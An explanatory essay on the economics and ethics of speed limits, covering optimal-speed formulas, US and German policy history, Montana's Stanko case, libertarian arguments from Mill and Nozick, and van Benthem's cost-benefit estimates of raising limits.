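# Speed limits and the economics of regulating risky behaviour: how to weigh safety rules against individual choice

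## What a speed limit does, and the terms needed to judge one

A speed limit is the maximum speed at which vehicles may legally travel on a stretch of road. It restricts a choice that millions of people would otherwise make for themselves every day. Governments impose speed limits to reduce deaths, injuries, pollution and sometimes fuel use. Whether they should is partly an ethical question and partly a calculation that starts with a single driver.

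Suppose she is on an open rural motorway in good weather, deciding between 55 and 65 miles per hour (mph). The faster speed gets her home earlier but burns more fuel. *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?* (van Benthem, 2011) cites US government tests on the cars of 1990 in which fuel economy fell by 18 percent between those two speeds. She is also more likely to crash, because a faster car is harder to steer around a hazard and gives her less time to react, and a crash is more likely to kill her. She can weigh all of this for herself. But she may also hit somebody else, and the people who live beside the road breathe her exhaust. In the same tests, carbon monoxide emissions per mile tripled between 55 and 65 mph, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose by about half.

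An external cost, or externality, is a cost that falls on people other than the one who chose the activity. In *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, van Benthem (2015) sorts the consequences of speed by who bears them. The driver gains the time saved and pays for the fuel. Other people bear the health and climate effects of pollution, and the driver and others share the cost of crashes.

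Economists compare travel time with the risk of death by valuing both in money. The value of travel time is what a traveller would pay to save an hour on the road. Segal (1987), in *Limits for Motor Vehicles*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives an example from opponents of the American limit. Driving 550 miles at 55 mph instead of 70 might save $5 in petrol, but the trip would take two hours longer, so anyone who valued an hour at more than $2.50 would lose by slowing down. The example leaves out the risk of dying, which economists value using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In an invented example, 100,000 drivers would each pay $40 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $4 million to prevent one expected death, so their VSL is $4 million.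 This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for that sum.

### The driver's best speed and everyone's

With these two values in hand, one can write down the speed that suits the driver. Jondrow, Bowes and Levy (1983), in *The Optimum Speed Limit*, did so in a few lines. A mile at speed *S* takes 1/*S* hours, so each extra mph saves about 1/*S*² hours per mile, a gain that shrinks quickly as speed rises. Going from 30 to 40 mph saves 30 seconds a mile; going from 70 to 80 saves between six and seven. Let *v* be the value of travel time, *L* the value the driver puts on her own life (her VSL), *a* the extra chance of being killed per mile that one more mph brings, *p* the price of fuel and *g* the extra fuel per mile. She gains by speeding up until one more mph costs her as much as it saves:

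*v*/*S*² = *La* + *pg*, which gives *S* = √(*v* / (*La* + *pg*))

A driver's private optimum is the speed at which her own benefits exceed her own costs by the most. It is higher for drivers whose time is worth more, and lower for those who value staying alive more or pay more for petrol.

The social optimum is the speed that maximizes total benefits minus total costs, counting everyone affected. Its formula has one more term, *La**, where *a** is the extra chance per mile of killing somebody else. This term makes the denominator larger, so the best speed is lower. Jondrow and colleagues also included an external cost typical of the period, the higher price Americans paid foreign oil producers because faster driving raised demand. They left out pollution. In their example, drivers would choose 85 mph without a limit, value their time at $15 an hour, and add half as much risk to others as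 to themselves. The social optimum is then 75.5 mph. If drivers would choose 75 mph instead, it is 65.3 mph.

The economists describe the data behind these figures as "crude". The figures also assume that all drivers are alike, well informed and rational, and this assumption matters more than the data. If drivers differ, no single speed is right for all of them. If they misjudge the risk, the speed they choose is not their private optimum, and a limit might benefit them as well as the people around them.

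The textbook remedy for an external cost is a corrective tax, a charge equal to the external cost of an act, so that people take that cost into account when deciding how to act. (It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou.) On the road, this would mean a meter in the car that charged for each mile according to speed, traffic and weather. Drivers would then slow to the social optimum, and a surgeon on the way to an emergency could pay to go faster. A speed limit is a much cruder tool. van Benthem notes that it ignores traffic and weather, takes discretion away from drivers, and may mislead them in bad conditions, such as fog, if they assume the posted limit is a safe speed. He concludes that external costs justify a limit only if they push the private and social optima far enough apart to make such a blunt rule worthwhile.

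### The American limit, 1974 to 1995, and the German exception

Much of the evidence economists use comes from the United States, where federal policy on speed changed three times in just over twenty years, mostly for reasons other than those above. Before 1974 the states set their own limits. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, petrol ran short, and on 2 January 1974 President Richard Nixon signed the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974). The Act's stated purpose was to conserve fuel, and Nixon put the likely saving at nearly 200,000 barrels a day in his *Statement on Signing the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*.

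The Act barred the federal government from approving highway projects in any state whose maximum speed limit was above 55 mph, but it did not itself set a limit. The Federal Highway Administration, in *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*, still maintains that there "never was a national speed limit", since a state could keep a higher one and lose the federal highway money. No state kept a higher limit.

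The measure was due to lapse by the end of June 1975, but road deaths fell from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974. Americans had also driven less during the shortage, yet safety experts gave the limit most of the credit, according to Segal. At the end of 1974 Congress voted to make the limit permanent, and a rule introduced to save fuel became a safety rule. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated the fuel saving at only 167,000 barrels a day, less than 2 percent of what the country's road traffic burned.

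Opposition was strongest in the West, where roads cross hundreds of miles of open country with little traffic. The panel recommended 55 mph for almost all roads but split over the rural interstates, the long-distance motorways outside towns, where the limit added about four times as much travel time per life saved as on the rest of the system. The panel called that choice political rather than scientific and left it to Congress. In the spring of 1987, Congress allowed states to raise the limit to 65 mph on interstates outside urban areas of 50,000 people or more. The House approved the change by 217 to 206. President Ronald Reagan liked the amendment but vetoed the highway bill containing it because he thought the bill was too expensive. The Senate overrode his veto with exactly the two-thirds majority it needed.

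Seven northeastern states kept 55 mph on their rural interstates while the other eligible states adopted 65, and many highways of similar design had to stay at 55 because they lacked the interstate label. Van Benthem explains that the label often depended on when the road was built or on national defence rather than on how safe the road was. Researchers could therefore compare roads where the limit had changed with similar roads where it had not.

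President Clinton signed the repeal of the national speed limit on 28 November 1995, again as part of a larger highway bill. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Signing the National Highway System Designation Act of 1995*, wrote that he was "deeply disturbed" by the end of the limit. The states regained full control of their speed limits. They also no longer had to send the federal government data on how fast people drove, the Federal Highway Administration notes. California soon raised the limit to 65 mph on 2,200 miles of highway and to 70 mph on another 1,272 miles, most of which had already had an increase in 1987.

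Germany is the exception because long rural sections of its motorways, the autobahns, have no general speed limit for cars. Many other stretches have posted limits, and general limits apply in towns (50 km/h) and on country roads (100 km/h). Where there is no limit, drivers must still keep the car under control and suit their speed to the road, traffic, visibility and weather, so they must meet a legal standard but can choose their own speed within it. Proposals for a general limit on the autobahns come back regularly. *Verkehrsminister lehnt generelles Tempolimit auf Autobahnen ab* (2026) reports that the new transport minister, Steffen Bilger, ruled one out in July 2026 for the current government's term. He was still unsympathetic to the idea on television in November, in an appearance Hauberg (2026) covers in *Einschränkung ihrer Freiheit* ("restriction of their freedom").

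### Posted, chosen and enforced speed

So far "the limit" has meant the posted limit, the number on the sign. The chosen speed is the speed at which people actually drive, and the enforced speed is the speed above which they can expect a penalty. In the United States of the 1980s, these three speeds differed noticeably.

Federal law required each state to show that at least half its drivers obeyed the 55 mph limit, or lose up to 10 percent of its federal highway money. Some surveys found as many as 75 percent of motorists breaking the limit. Segal reports allegations that states met the target by putting their measuring devices on steep uphill stretches, or by stationing troopers in plain view beside them. The federal government first found against a state in January 1987. That state, Arizona, stood to lose $510,000, or 1 percent of its funds for the year. Fines also differed greatly between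 states. Ohio fined a driver caught at 65 mph $100, while Montana and Nevada charged only $5, which made the limit closer to a small toll than to a prohibition. According to the Transportation Research Board's preface to the Academy's study, Congress was worried about weak penalties as early as 1982, when several states had reduced theirs.

Even where the police were stricter, some drivers expected not to be stopped until they were 5 to 10 mph over the 55 mph limit, so the enforced limit was about 60 or 65 mph. The public seems to have been comfortable with this. In a Gallup poll released in 1986, 66 percent of Americans favoured the 55 mph limit and 17 percent said they always kept to it.

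A change in the posted limit therefore need not change the chosen speed by the same amount. van Benthem measured the response with hourly speed records from California, Oregon and Washington, comparing roads whose limit went up with roads whose limit did not. When the limit rose by 10 mph, average speed rose by only 3 to 4 mph. He offers several reasons. Congestion or poor visibility, rather than the limit, sometimes holds drivers back, and some drivers were already content at or below the old limit. The effect also built up over several years as drivers adjusted. The 85th percentile speed, which 85 percent of drivers on a road do not exceed, rose by about as much as the average, so the increase was not just due to a few speeders.

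Estimates of a limit's costs and benefits have to use the speed drivers choose. A trip of 100 miles takes 100 minutes at 60 mph and 86 minutes at 70, but if drivers respond to a 10 mph higher limit by going 3.5 mph faster, it takes about 94, and well over half the promised saving disappears. Politicians do not always make this adjustment. When the Netherlands raised its motorway limit from 120 to 130 km/h in 2011, the transport minister spoke of cutting travel time by up to eight percent, which is roughly the saving if every driver went at exactly the old limit before the change and exactly the new one after it. Any extra deaths that follow a 10 mph rise in the limit likewise result from a much smaller rise in speed, so each mph that drivers actually add is more dangerous than the change in the limit would suggest.

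### Four positions

A government sets the speed limit and has some control over how the police enforce it. People disagree about how it should use these powers, and most take one of four views. Some would let drivers choose their speed, since drivers know their own time, cars and tolerance for risk better than a legislature can. Others would limit speed only to protect the people whom a fast driver may kill, injure or make ill. A third group would also protect drivers from themselves, because drivers misjudge both the danger of speed and how much time it saves. Supporters of Vision Zero, the policy Sweden adopted in 1997, refuse to accept more deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. They hold that no road death or serious injury is acceptable, and that those who design the roads must build them accordingly.

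## The case for leaving speed to drivers

People who would leave speed to drivers usually start from the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. This principle rules out speed limits meant to protect careless drivers from themselves, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a limit for another reason.

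Defenders of fast driving also claim that speeding in itself harms nobody. A man who drives at 90 mph along an empty motorway and gets home safely has left no one worse off. If he hits somebody, the law can punish him and make him pay compensation. On this view, the law should punish drivers only for the harm they cause. In a 2008 post on the blog Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that he preferred the lightly policed roads he had seen in Europe. He would rather travel at 160 km/h and watch the road than watch his mirror for police, "even if my life expectancy slightly falls". One reader agreed, adding that speed alone rarely hurts anyone else and that the real dangers were tailgating and driving too fast for the conditions. Caplan had counted only his own life expectancy, and another reader, a father, answered that speeders were putting his one-year-old at risk.

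### Whether imposing a risk is a wrong

Mill himself agrees with the father. In the same book, he places acts that damage other people, or carry "a definite risk of damage" to them, outside the province of liberty, though this leaves open how much risk is enough.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian Nozick (1974) treats a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Breaking someone's arm crosses it, whereas driving past him at 90 mph only might. The natural-rights tradition treats even stealing a penny as a violation, so it has no minimum harm from which to derive a minimum risk. Nobody could drive if every risk counted as a violation, but a stranger could play Russian roulette on a passer-by if only harm that was certain to happen counted. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled line in between.

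Small risks also add up. Suppose each fast trip carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a stranger. Nobody has reason to fear any particular trip, but if drivers make 100 million such trips a year, about ten strangers would die. Nozick describes the general case, in which the total is frightening although no single act is, and no one person is responsible for the fear. Banning all the acts would be too strict, because some could go ahead without ill effect, but somebody has to decide which. He notes that a society might allow trains and mines even if they endanger passers-by as much as Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, because it values them more than the game.

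He sees three ways to treat a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish it even when nobody gets hurt.
2. Allow it, provided the actor compensates anyone he actually hurts.
3. Allow it, provided he compensates everyone he puts at risk, hurt or not.

A speed limit is a rule of the first kind. People who want the law to punish only harm favour something close to the second. The third resembles a corrective tax on speed, except that the money would go to the people in danger. This third rule makes sense if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing, perhaps because the people exposed know of it and are afraid. Nozick considers that view without adopting it, and he thinks the payments would be enormously expensive to administer.

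The second option, making drivers compensate their victims afterwards, is cheaper to run but works badly for deaths, because a driver cannot compensate the person he has killed. Many drivers also could not pay what a court might award. Nozick asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" But he also thinks a ban can be unfair. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so forbidding him to drive may prevent no harm, yet it puts him at a serious disadvantage in a society built around the car. Nozick concludes that other people may forbid him to drive but must compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis.

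The best-known libertarian treatment of the subject, Nozick's, does not support the claim that the law must wait for harm to occur. Nozick explicitly rejects the view that prohibiting risky activities is illegitimate. His principle of compensation would probably not help a speeding motorist either. It covers people whom a ban leaves worse off than in the normal situation, not those who have merely lost their favourite option, and a motorist who may still drive at 65 mph has lost a few minutes. Not every libertarian accepts Nozick's broader attempt to justify the state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that it fails at every step.

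A better defence of fast driving comes from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. He suggested that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, since each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in exchange. Nozick objects that the bargain is unfair to some, such as children who die before they have imposed any risks. This objection is much weaker on a rural motorway, where almost everyone exposed to fast cars is travelling in one and most chose to be there, than on a street with a school, where many of the people at risk are on foot and get nothing from the exchange.

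### What drivers know

Drivers differ in ways a legislature cannot see, such as how much of a hurry they are in and how worn their tyres are. Under the formula for the private optimum, the best speed rises with the square root of the value of travel time, so if a driver whose time is worth $10 an hour would do best at 60 mph, an otherwise identical driver whose time is worth $20 would do best at about 85. A limit of 70 would make no difference to the first driver but would keep the second below their best speed. A law student made a similar point on a web page called *Question of the Week, Month, Whatever* (January 1996). He wrote that most people already drove at a prudent speed, whether that was 65 mph around Charlotte or 95 on rural interstates in Georgia, and that what was prudent in his six-cylinder Acura would be absurd in some other cars.

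One of Caplan's readers saw the same differences as a reason to prefer the American limits, because lorries and compact cars share the road and their drivers put very different values on staying alive. He would agree with Caplan if all drivers were sober and careful and had similar cars.

A driver knows better than any official what an hour is worth to her, but she has no such advantage in judging the danger she poses to others. In a market, prices would make her aware of that danger. Little on the road does so, though one of Caplan's readers suggested that Europe's much higher petrol prices already make drivers pay for part of it.

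### The 85th percentile rule

Traffic engineers apply the knowledge argument when they set speed limits. They measure how fast vehicles travel on a road when traffic and weather aren't slowing them, find the 85th percentile speed, and post a limit close to it. The Montana Department of Transportation's *Speed Limits* explains that drivers take the road into account when they choose a comfortable speed, so the speed most of them consider prudent is evidence about the road. California's transport department, Caltrans (2023), describes the 85th percentile as one standard deviation above the average speed and as the upper limit of what is reasonable. For example, if speeds on a road average 60 mph with a standard deviation of 6, the 85th percentile is about 66 and the sign would probably read 65. Roughly one driver in six or seven would break such a limit, whereas most drivers on some roads broke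 the 55 mph limit.

American engineers adopted the practice around the middle of the twentieth century. They later found support for it in David Solomon's 1964 study of crashes on rural highways, in which drivers near the average speed or a little above it crashed least. However, researchers dispute whether differences in speed matter more than speed itself. Engineers also had a reason that has little to do with liberty. In a proposal, the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD, 2007) described the purpose of setting a limit for a particular road as getting more of the traffic into a single 10 mph band, so that vehicles interfere with each other less. The committee wanted every such limit to be based on a study of how fast people were already driving, and this became a requirement in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for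 American road signs, signals and markings.

A weakness of the rule is that it uses only the speeds drivers choose and takes no account of pedestrians. A wide, straight road through a town encourages drivers to go fast, and their speeds then justify a high limit. If the higher limit raises speeds further, even by just the 3 to 4 mph that van Benthem found for each 10 mph increase in motorway limits, the next study will support a higher limit still.

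Federal officials reduced the rule's weight in the eleventh edition of the manual, which took effect in January 2024. The draft drew more than 17,000 submissions, many of them from people who believed that engineers had to set limits at the 85th percentile. The Federal Highway Administration replied in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023) that no such requirement had ever existed. The old manual did require an analysis of the speeds people drove, but the new edition only recommends one, and instead requires engineers to consider the road's context. The speeds drivers choose are now one of six recommended factors, along with the crash record, the road's surroundings and its physical characteristics. Under the new edition, the 85th percentile should not be the only consideration on urban and suburban main roads or on rural main streets.

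On motorways and on rural highways outside built-up areas, the agency still advises posting a limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile, once engineers have considered the other factors, because pedestrians and cyclists are generally absent. Fried's exchange of risks also looks fairest on these roads. The agency warns against limits below the median speed, which tend to encourage "excessive violations". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had gone further than the agency and recommended dropping the 85th percentile altogether. Corrections published in March 2026, also titled *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), left the agency's advice unchanged.

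Professional opinion has moved in the same direction. The Institute of Transportation Engineers now advises in *Setting Speed Limits* that when drivers exceed the speed planned for a road, engineers should review the road and its surroundings before considering a higher limit. Engineers once took a high 85th-percentile speed as evidence that the limit was wrong, but they may now take it as evidence of a problem with the street.

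### Distrust of the regulator

People who accept that risk to others can justify a speed limit may still doubt that governments will choose the right one. American history gives some grounds for this doubt. Congress introduced the 55 mph limit to save oil and repealed it as part of a larger highway bill, and neither decision depended on calculating which limit would be best for society.

Another complaint is that limits exist to raise money. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib called the interstate between Richmond and Washington a "Revenue Extraction Zone", and another was sure that the police wrote more tickets in the last week of the month. A third suggested, less cynically, that speeding tickets are easy to count and managers reward what they can count. These readers gave no figures, and their complaints are more about enforcement than the limits themselves. But the two are connected,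 because a town that wants fines does best with a limit that most drivers break. Revenue cannot explain every unpopular limit, however. Montana charged only $5 for breaking the federal limit, which hardly suggests that it was trying to raise money.

Some people also suspect that officials set limits for the least able driver in the worst car, so that everyone else loses time. A reader who partly agreed pointed to Germany, where learners needed 25 to 45 hours of professional instruction and a licence cost at least €2,500. If bad drivers are the problem, a country can train them or keep them off the road instead of slowing everybody down. But stricter licensing is also regulation, and it excludes some people from driving altogether.

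The newspaper columnist Jeff Jacoby writes in *Speed Didn't Kill* that most people drive at a prudent speed whatever the posted limit, and that average speeds rose by only 3 mph when the 55 mph limit ended. If so, the limit did little for safety, but it also did little to restrict drivers' choice of speed, which weakens the argument from liberty. The remaining objection is that a low limit turns ordinary drivers into offenders and lets the police choose which of them to punish.

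### Montana's "reasonable and prudent" rule

Montana has tried leaving speed to drivers. A 1955 law required motorists to drive in a careful and prudent manner, at a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper" given the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road and the view ahead. The federal limit displaced this rule in 1974, and when Congress repealed that limit in 1995, the old rule returned for daytime driving. At night, numerical limits of 55 or 65 mph still applied, depending on the road.

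Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes an essay by the novelist Walter Kirn, who remembered the period fondly. He wrote that the vagueness forced him to think about conditions, that he drove more consciously than ever before, and that he "felt like a grown-up". The most attractive argument for discretion is that a number can take the place of judgement, and a driver who has to work out a safe speed may pay more attention to the road.

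At about eight on a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrolman followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles along Highway 200, at a steady 85 mph. It was daylight, and there were a couple of cars coming the other way. The road was dry, but it was narrow and hilly, with no shoulders and an occasional bump from frost. Stanko was fifty, drove 50,000 miles a year and testified that he had never had an accident. The officer considered 85 unsafe there but did not say what speed would have been safe, and two juries convicted Stanko.

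In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), four of the Montana Supreme Court's seven justices overturned the conviction and struck down the rule as a limit on speed. A criminal law has to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and give the police enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement, and the majority found that this rule did neither. The justices asked the state's Attorney General how fast a person could legally drive a sound new car on a clear, dry interstate with little traffic. He answered that it would depend on the place and ultimately on the officer's discretion. About 190 officers were on the road, each using their own judgement, and the statute listed the factors they should consider but not how to weigh them.

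The majority also rejected the knowledge argument, at least for roads like this one. To find a reasonable speed on Highway 200, a driver would need to compare how far he could see with how far his car would take to stop. The court said that highway engineers do this work and that the average motorist is not qualified to do it. The facts of the case support this. The patrolman had followed the Camaro at a distance of 249 to 374 feet without losing sight of it, so the court took the view ahead to be clear for at least that far. A car at 85 mph covers that distance in two to three seconds. It needs roughly 530 feet to stop if the driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry surface.

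Three justices dissented. Justice Jim Regnier, joined by Justice Karla Gray, thought that driving 85 mph on a two-lane road with steep hills, sharp curves and ranch entrances was plainly unreasonable, so Stanko could not complain that the law was vague. Chief Justice J. A. Turnage pointed out that Montanans had apparently understood the rule for 43 years.

The ruling separates two arguments that usually go together, one for drivers' freedom and one against official discretion. Compared with a numerical limit, a standard gives drivers more freedom to choose a speed, but it also gives police and juries more freedom to decide afterwards whether that choice was a crime. Anyone who distrusts the authorities should therefore prefer a numerical limit, which constrains officers as well as motorists. A generous limit based on the 85th percentile of traffic speeds would preserve much of the same freedom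 and give drivers fair warning of what is illegal. The court objected to punishing speed alone without specifying a limit, and prosecutors could still bring careless or reckless driving charges against people who lose control or endanger others.

For about five months after the ruling, Montana had no enforceable general daytime speed limit. Opponents of speed limits, including one of Caplan's readers, have argued that deaths did not rise. Five months in a state with fewer than a million people provides too little evidence to settle the matter either way. The legislature adopted numerical limits in 1999, and on 28 May the highway patrol began ticketing drivers who exceeded 75 mph on the interstates. Kirn responded by treating 75 as a minimum.

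Others were glad to have a numerical limit again. Looking back in *The Legendary Montanabahn*, Brown (2015), a Montana newspaper editor, blames the end of the old rule on nuisance and vagueness more than on safety, and admits that driving without a numerical limit had come to seem "increasingly awful". State legislators were then considering raising the limit to 80 mph on the interstates. Montana also kept part of the old standard. The Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* sets limits of 70 mph by day and 65 by night on most other highways, but still requires drivers to go more slowly when conditions call for it, so a driver doing 70 in thick fog can be breaking the law.

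## The case for limits that protect other people

People who take the second view accept Mill's principle and much of the knowledge argument. They would limit a driver's speed only because some of the harm it causes falls on other people. The case for a limit then depends on how large that harm to others is and how much faster people drive because they ignore it.

### The gap between the private and social optimum

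Let *w* be the value of travel time per hour and *v* the speed in km/h. A kilometre takes 1/*v* hours, so it costs *w*/*v* in time. Suppose it also costs *kv*ⁿ in crashes, where *k* depends on the road and *n* measures how steeply the danger rises with speed. (Researchers estimate *n* from how deaths change when traffic speeds up or slows down.) Jondrow and colleagues assumed that every extra mph adds the same risk, whereas here each one adds more than the last. The cost of a kilometre to everyone is

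*C* = *w*/*v* + *kv*ⁿ

Going slightly faster saves *w*/*v*² in time and adds *nkv*ⁿ⁻¹ in crashes. The total cost is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives the social optimum:

*v*ⁿ⁺¹ = *w*/(*nk*)

A driver who bears only a share *s* of the crash cost makes the same calculation with *sk* in place of *k*, so the best speed for her is *s*^(−1/(*n*+1)) times the social optimum. With *n* = 4 and *s* = 0.5, she drives 15 percent too fast, or 115 km/h when the social optimum is 100 km/h.

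Suppose an hour is worth €20. At the social optimum of 100 km/h, each kilometre costs 20 cents in time and 5 cents in crashes. At 115 km/h, it costs 17.4 cents in time and 8.7 cents in crashes. A driver who speeds up from 100 to 115 km/h gains about 0.7 cents per kilometre, while everyone else loses about 1.9 cents. The total cost rises by less than 5 percent, which an economist might think too little to justify a blunt rule. Someone who starts from Mill's principle would focus more on the 1.9 cents, because the people who lose it never agreed to the trade.

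The gap is not very sensitive to the driver's share of the cost. A driver who bore a quarter of it would drive 32 percent too fast, and one who bore three quarters would drive 6 percent too fast. On motorways the share may well be close to three quarters. In van Benthem's study, 52 percent of fatal highway accidents involved a single vehicle, and he counts the deaths of that vehicle's occupants as a private cost. In a crash between two cars, he assigns each driver half the cost. If all the other fatal accidents were two-car crashes, drivers would bear about 76 percent of the cost and go about 6 percent too fast. This calculation treats passengers as if they had chosen the speed, which is doubtful for children.

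Economists who counted little besides fatal crashes found little case for the American limit of 55 mph. When Jondrow and colleagues raised the harm to others in their 85 mph example from a quarter to three quarters of the driver's own risk, the best speed fell only from 78.5 to 72.9 mph. They estimated that a limit of 55 mph instead of 75.5 saved about 9,330 lives a year, at $3.2 million per life. Of the 57 federal safety measures in a survey they cite, only 12 cost more per life saved.

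### Raising the limit in California, Oregon and Washington

Van Benthem counted more of the costs and reached the opposite conclusion about the 55 mph limit. In 1987 Oregon and Washington raised the limit to 65 mph on nearly all their rural interstates, and California did so on more than half of its own, for a total of almost 2,300 miles of road. The limit stayed at 55 on urban highways and on rural principal arterials, which are long-distance highways that aren't interstates.

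Van Benthem compared the changes on these two groups of roads, a method called difference-in-differences. Safer cars and wider use of seat belts should affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. Because the roads were not equally dangerous before the change, he compared proportional changes in accidents. Oregon's rural interstates, for example, had 0.82 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, against 3.76 on its rural principal arterials. When he repeated the analysis without the most dangerous comparison roads, the estimated rise in fatal accidents was larger.

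When a 10 mph increase in the speed limit led drivers to go 3 to 4 mph faster, accidents rose by 9 to 15 percent and fatal accidents by 34 to 60 percent. The main estimates are increases of 44 percent for fatal accidents, 23.5 percent for accidents with incapacitating injuries and 13 percent for accidents that only damaged property, so crashes became more severe as well as more common.

A 44 percent rise is large for such a small change in speed. If traffic had been averaging 60 mph, an extra 3.5 mph with *n* = 4 would raise crash costs by about a quarter. But fatal accidents are rare (Oregon's rural interstates had about 24 a year), and van Benthem's standard error is consistent with a rise anywhere between about 15 and 80 percent. The timing is also odd, because accidents jumped in the first year while speeds rose gradually over several. He suggests that drivers were adjusting to new conditions.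 If so, some of the early crashes may have been caused more by the change itself than by the higher speed.

Around the affected freeways, carbon monoxide concentrations rose by 14 to 24 percent, nitrogen oxides by 8 to 15 percent and ozone by 1 to 11 percent. Fine particles did not rise measurably. This supports the method, because petrol cars emit very few fine particles, while diesel lorries, whose speed limit had not changed, emit many. The weak point is the small number of usable monitoring stations. Of the 431 in the three states, only 31 stood within three miles of an affected highway and reported both before and after the change, and few of those measured every pollutant. Van Benthem acknowledges that he could not estimate the effects with great precision.

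He then looked for harm to health in all of California's birth records from 1984 to 1990, which also cover fetal deaths late in pregnancy. Near the affected freeways, the risk of a third-trimester fetal death rose by 0.07 percentage points, or 9 percent, which amounts to between 4 and 36 additional deaths a year in the state. He found no significant effect on infant deaths, premature births or low birth weight.

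The fetal deaths are his most disturbing result, but the evidence for them is fragile. The third-trimester effect is statistically clear when he treats everyone within five miles of the freeway as exposed. When he uses three miles instead, the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although people closer to a road should breathe more of its exhaust. He attributes this to carbon monoxide rising faster between three and five miles out than nearer the road, but that pattern comes from the same few stations. He used only the smaller, three-mile estimates when he added up the costs.

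### Costs and benefits to the driver and to everyone

Van Benthem valued an hour at the average after-tax wage, $15.37, and a statistical life at $7.4 million, the figure used by the US Environmental Protection Agency, both in 2006 dollars. The time saved was worth $156 million a year, while the social costs were $345 million. When he added illness and early death among adults, which he inferred from other research on air pollution, the costs came to 3.5 times the benefits. Under different assumptions about health and the value of time, the ratio ranged from about two to seven.

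He also turned the calculation round and asked how low the VSL would have to be for the time saved to cover the costs. The answer depends on which costs one counts:

| Costs counted | VSL below which going faster pays (millions of 2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| The driver's own costs | 6.02 |
| Everyone's fatal accidents | 5.08 |
| The same, plus non-fatal accidents | 3.70 |
| The same, plus fuel and climate damage | 2.78 |
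| The same, plus fetal and infant health | 1.96 |
| The same, plus adult health | 0.87 |

Van Benthem found that a driver gained by going faster if she valued her own life at up to $6.0 million. The higher limit benefited society overall only if a life was worth less than $0.9 million, or less than $2.0 million excluding the uncertain effects on adult health. Both of society's thresholds are far below the values that governments use.

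The finding that drivers gained by speeding up is less secure than the finding that society lost. The private threshold of $6.0 million is below the EPA's $7.4 million, so a typical driver who valued her life at the EPA's figure would have done slightly better to keep to her old speed. Van Benthem replies that drivers differ and many would value their lives at less. The threshold also depends heavily on the value of time. When he valued personal trips at 60 percent of the wage, as the US Department of Transportation recommends, the private threshold fell to $2.4 million and the social threshold fell almost to zero. On those values, many people who sped up acted against their own interests as well as other people's.

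The main limitation of the study is the age of the cars. Half of the social costs were damage to health from pollution, and emissions from the 1990 fleet climbed steeply above 55 mph. By the time van Benthem wrote, the steep rise began at about 65 mph, so he expects that raising a limit from 55 to 65 would now do little pollution damage, unlike raising it from 65 to 75 or from 75 to 85. Even without pollution, the cost of fatal accidents alone outweighs the value of the time saved by the 1987 increase at the EPA's VSL, though not at the EPA's low value of $3.7 million.

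The evidence also combines data from different states and periods. California's transport department had destroyed its accident records from the period, so the crash estimates come from Oregon and Washington, while the birth records come from California. The speed estimates for California and Washington are based on the 1996 changes. Van Benthem left out the pleasure of driving fast and any change in the cost of enforcement. He could not calculate the best limit directly because he had measured only the effects of raising a limit of 55. He thinks the best limit was a little below 55, because driving slower than that hardly reduces fuel use or pollution any further.

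The states may not have known the costs were so high when they raised their limits. Much of the research on pollution and health did not yet exist in 1987, and official documents hardly mentioned the subject. Van Benthem also suggests a less innocent reason, that people from the cities saved time on rural freeways while the people who lived there breathed the exhaust. Fried's idea that everyone gains from exchanging normal risks works fairly well between motorists, but a family living beside the road breathes the pollution even if it never drives fast.

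### Whether fuel taxes already charge for speed

The most serious economic objection to limits that protect other people is that they are unnecessary if drivers already pay for these external costs. Tscharaktschiew (2020), in *Why are highway speed limits really justified?*, argues that most German drivers do, through the tax on fuel.

Suppose that driving at 130 km/h instead of 120 burns an extra 0.8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres. The German tax on petrol is 65.45 cents a litre (Sieg 2023, *The economic cost of a 130 kph speed limit in Germany*), so the faster driver pays about 52 cents more tax over that distance. This is a cost to her but a transfer for the country, since the government can spend the money or lower other taxes. Tscharaktschiew calls this the "government feedback effect". Her extra speed harms other people through crashes and exhaust, but the extra revenue benefits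 them. If the harm is worth less than 52 cents, the tax she pays already more than covers it.

It may seem that the fuel tax cannot pay for speed because it already has to pay for roads and congestion. But a driver choosing her speed compares one speed with another, so what matters is how much more tax she pays when she goes faster. If *f* is the fuel she burns per kilometre and *t* the tax per litre, the tax exactly offsets the crash costs to others when

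*t* × d*f*/d*v* = (1 − *s*)*nkv*ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the extra tax from driving one km/h faster, and the right side is the extra crash cost to other people. The energy a car needs to overcome air resistance rises with the square of its speed, so the extra tax grows roughly in proportion to *v*. With *n* = 4, the extra crash cost grows with *v*³. A fuel tax can therefore more than cover the external cost at moderate speeds but fall short at high speeds.

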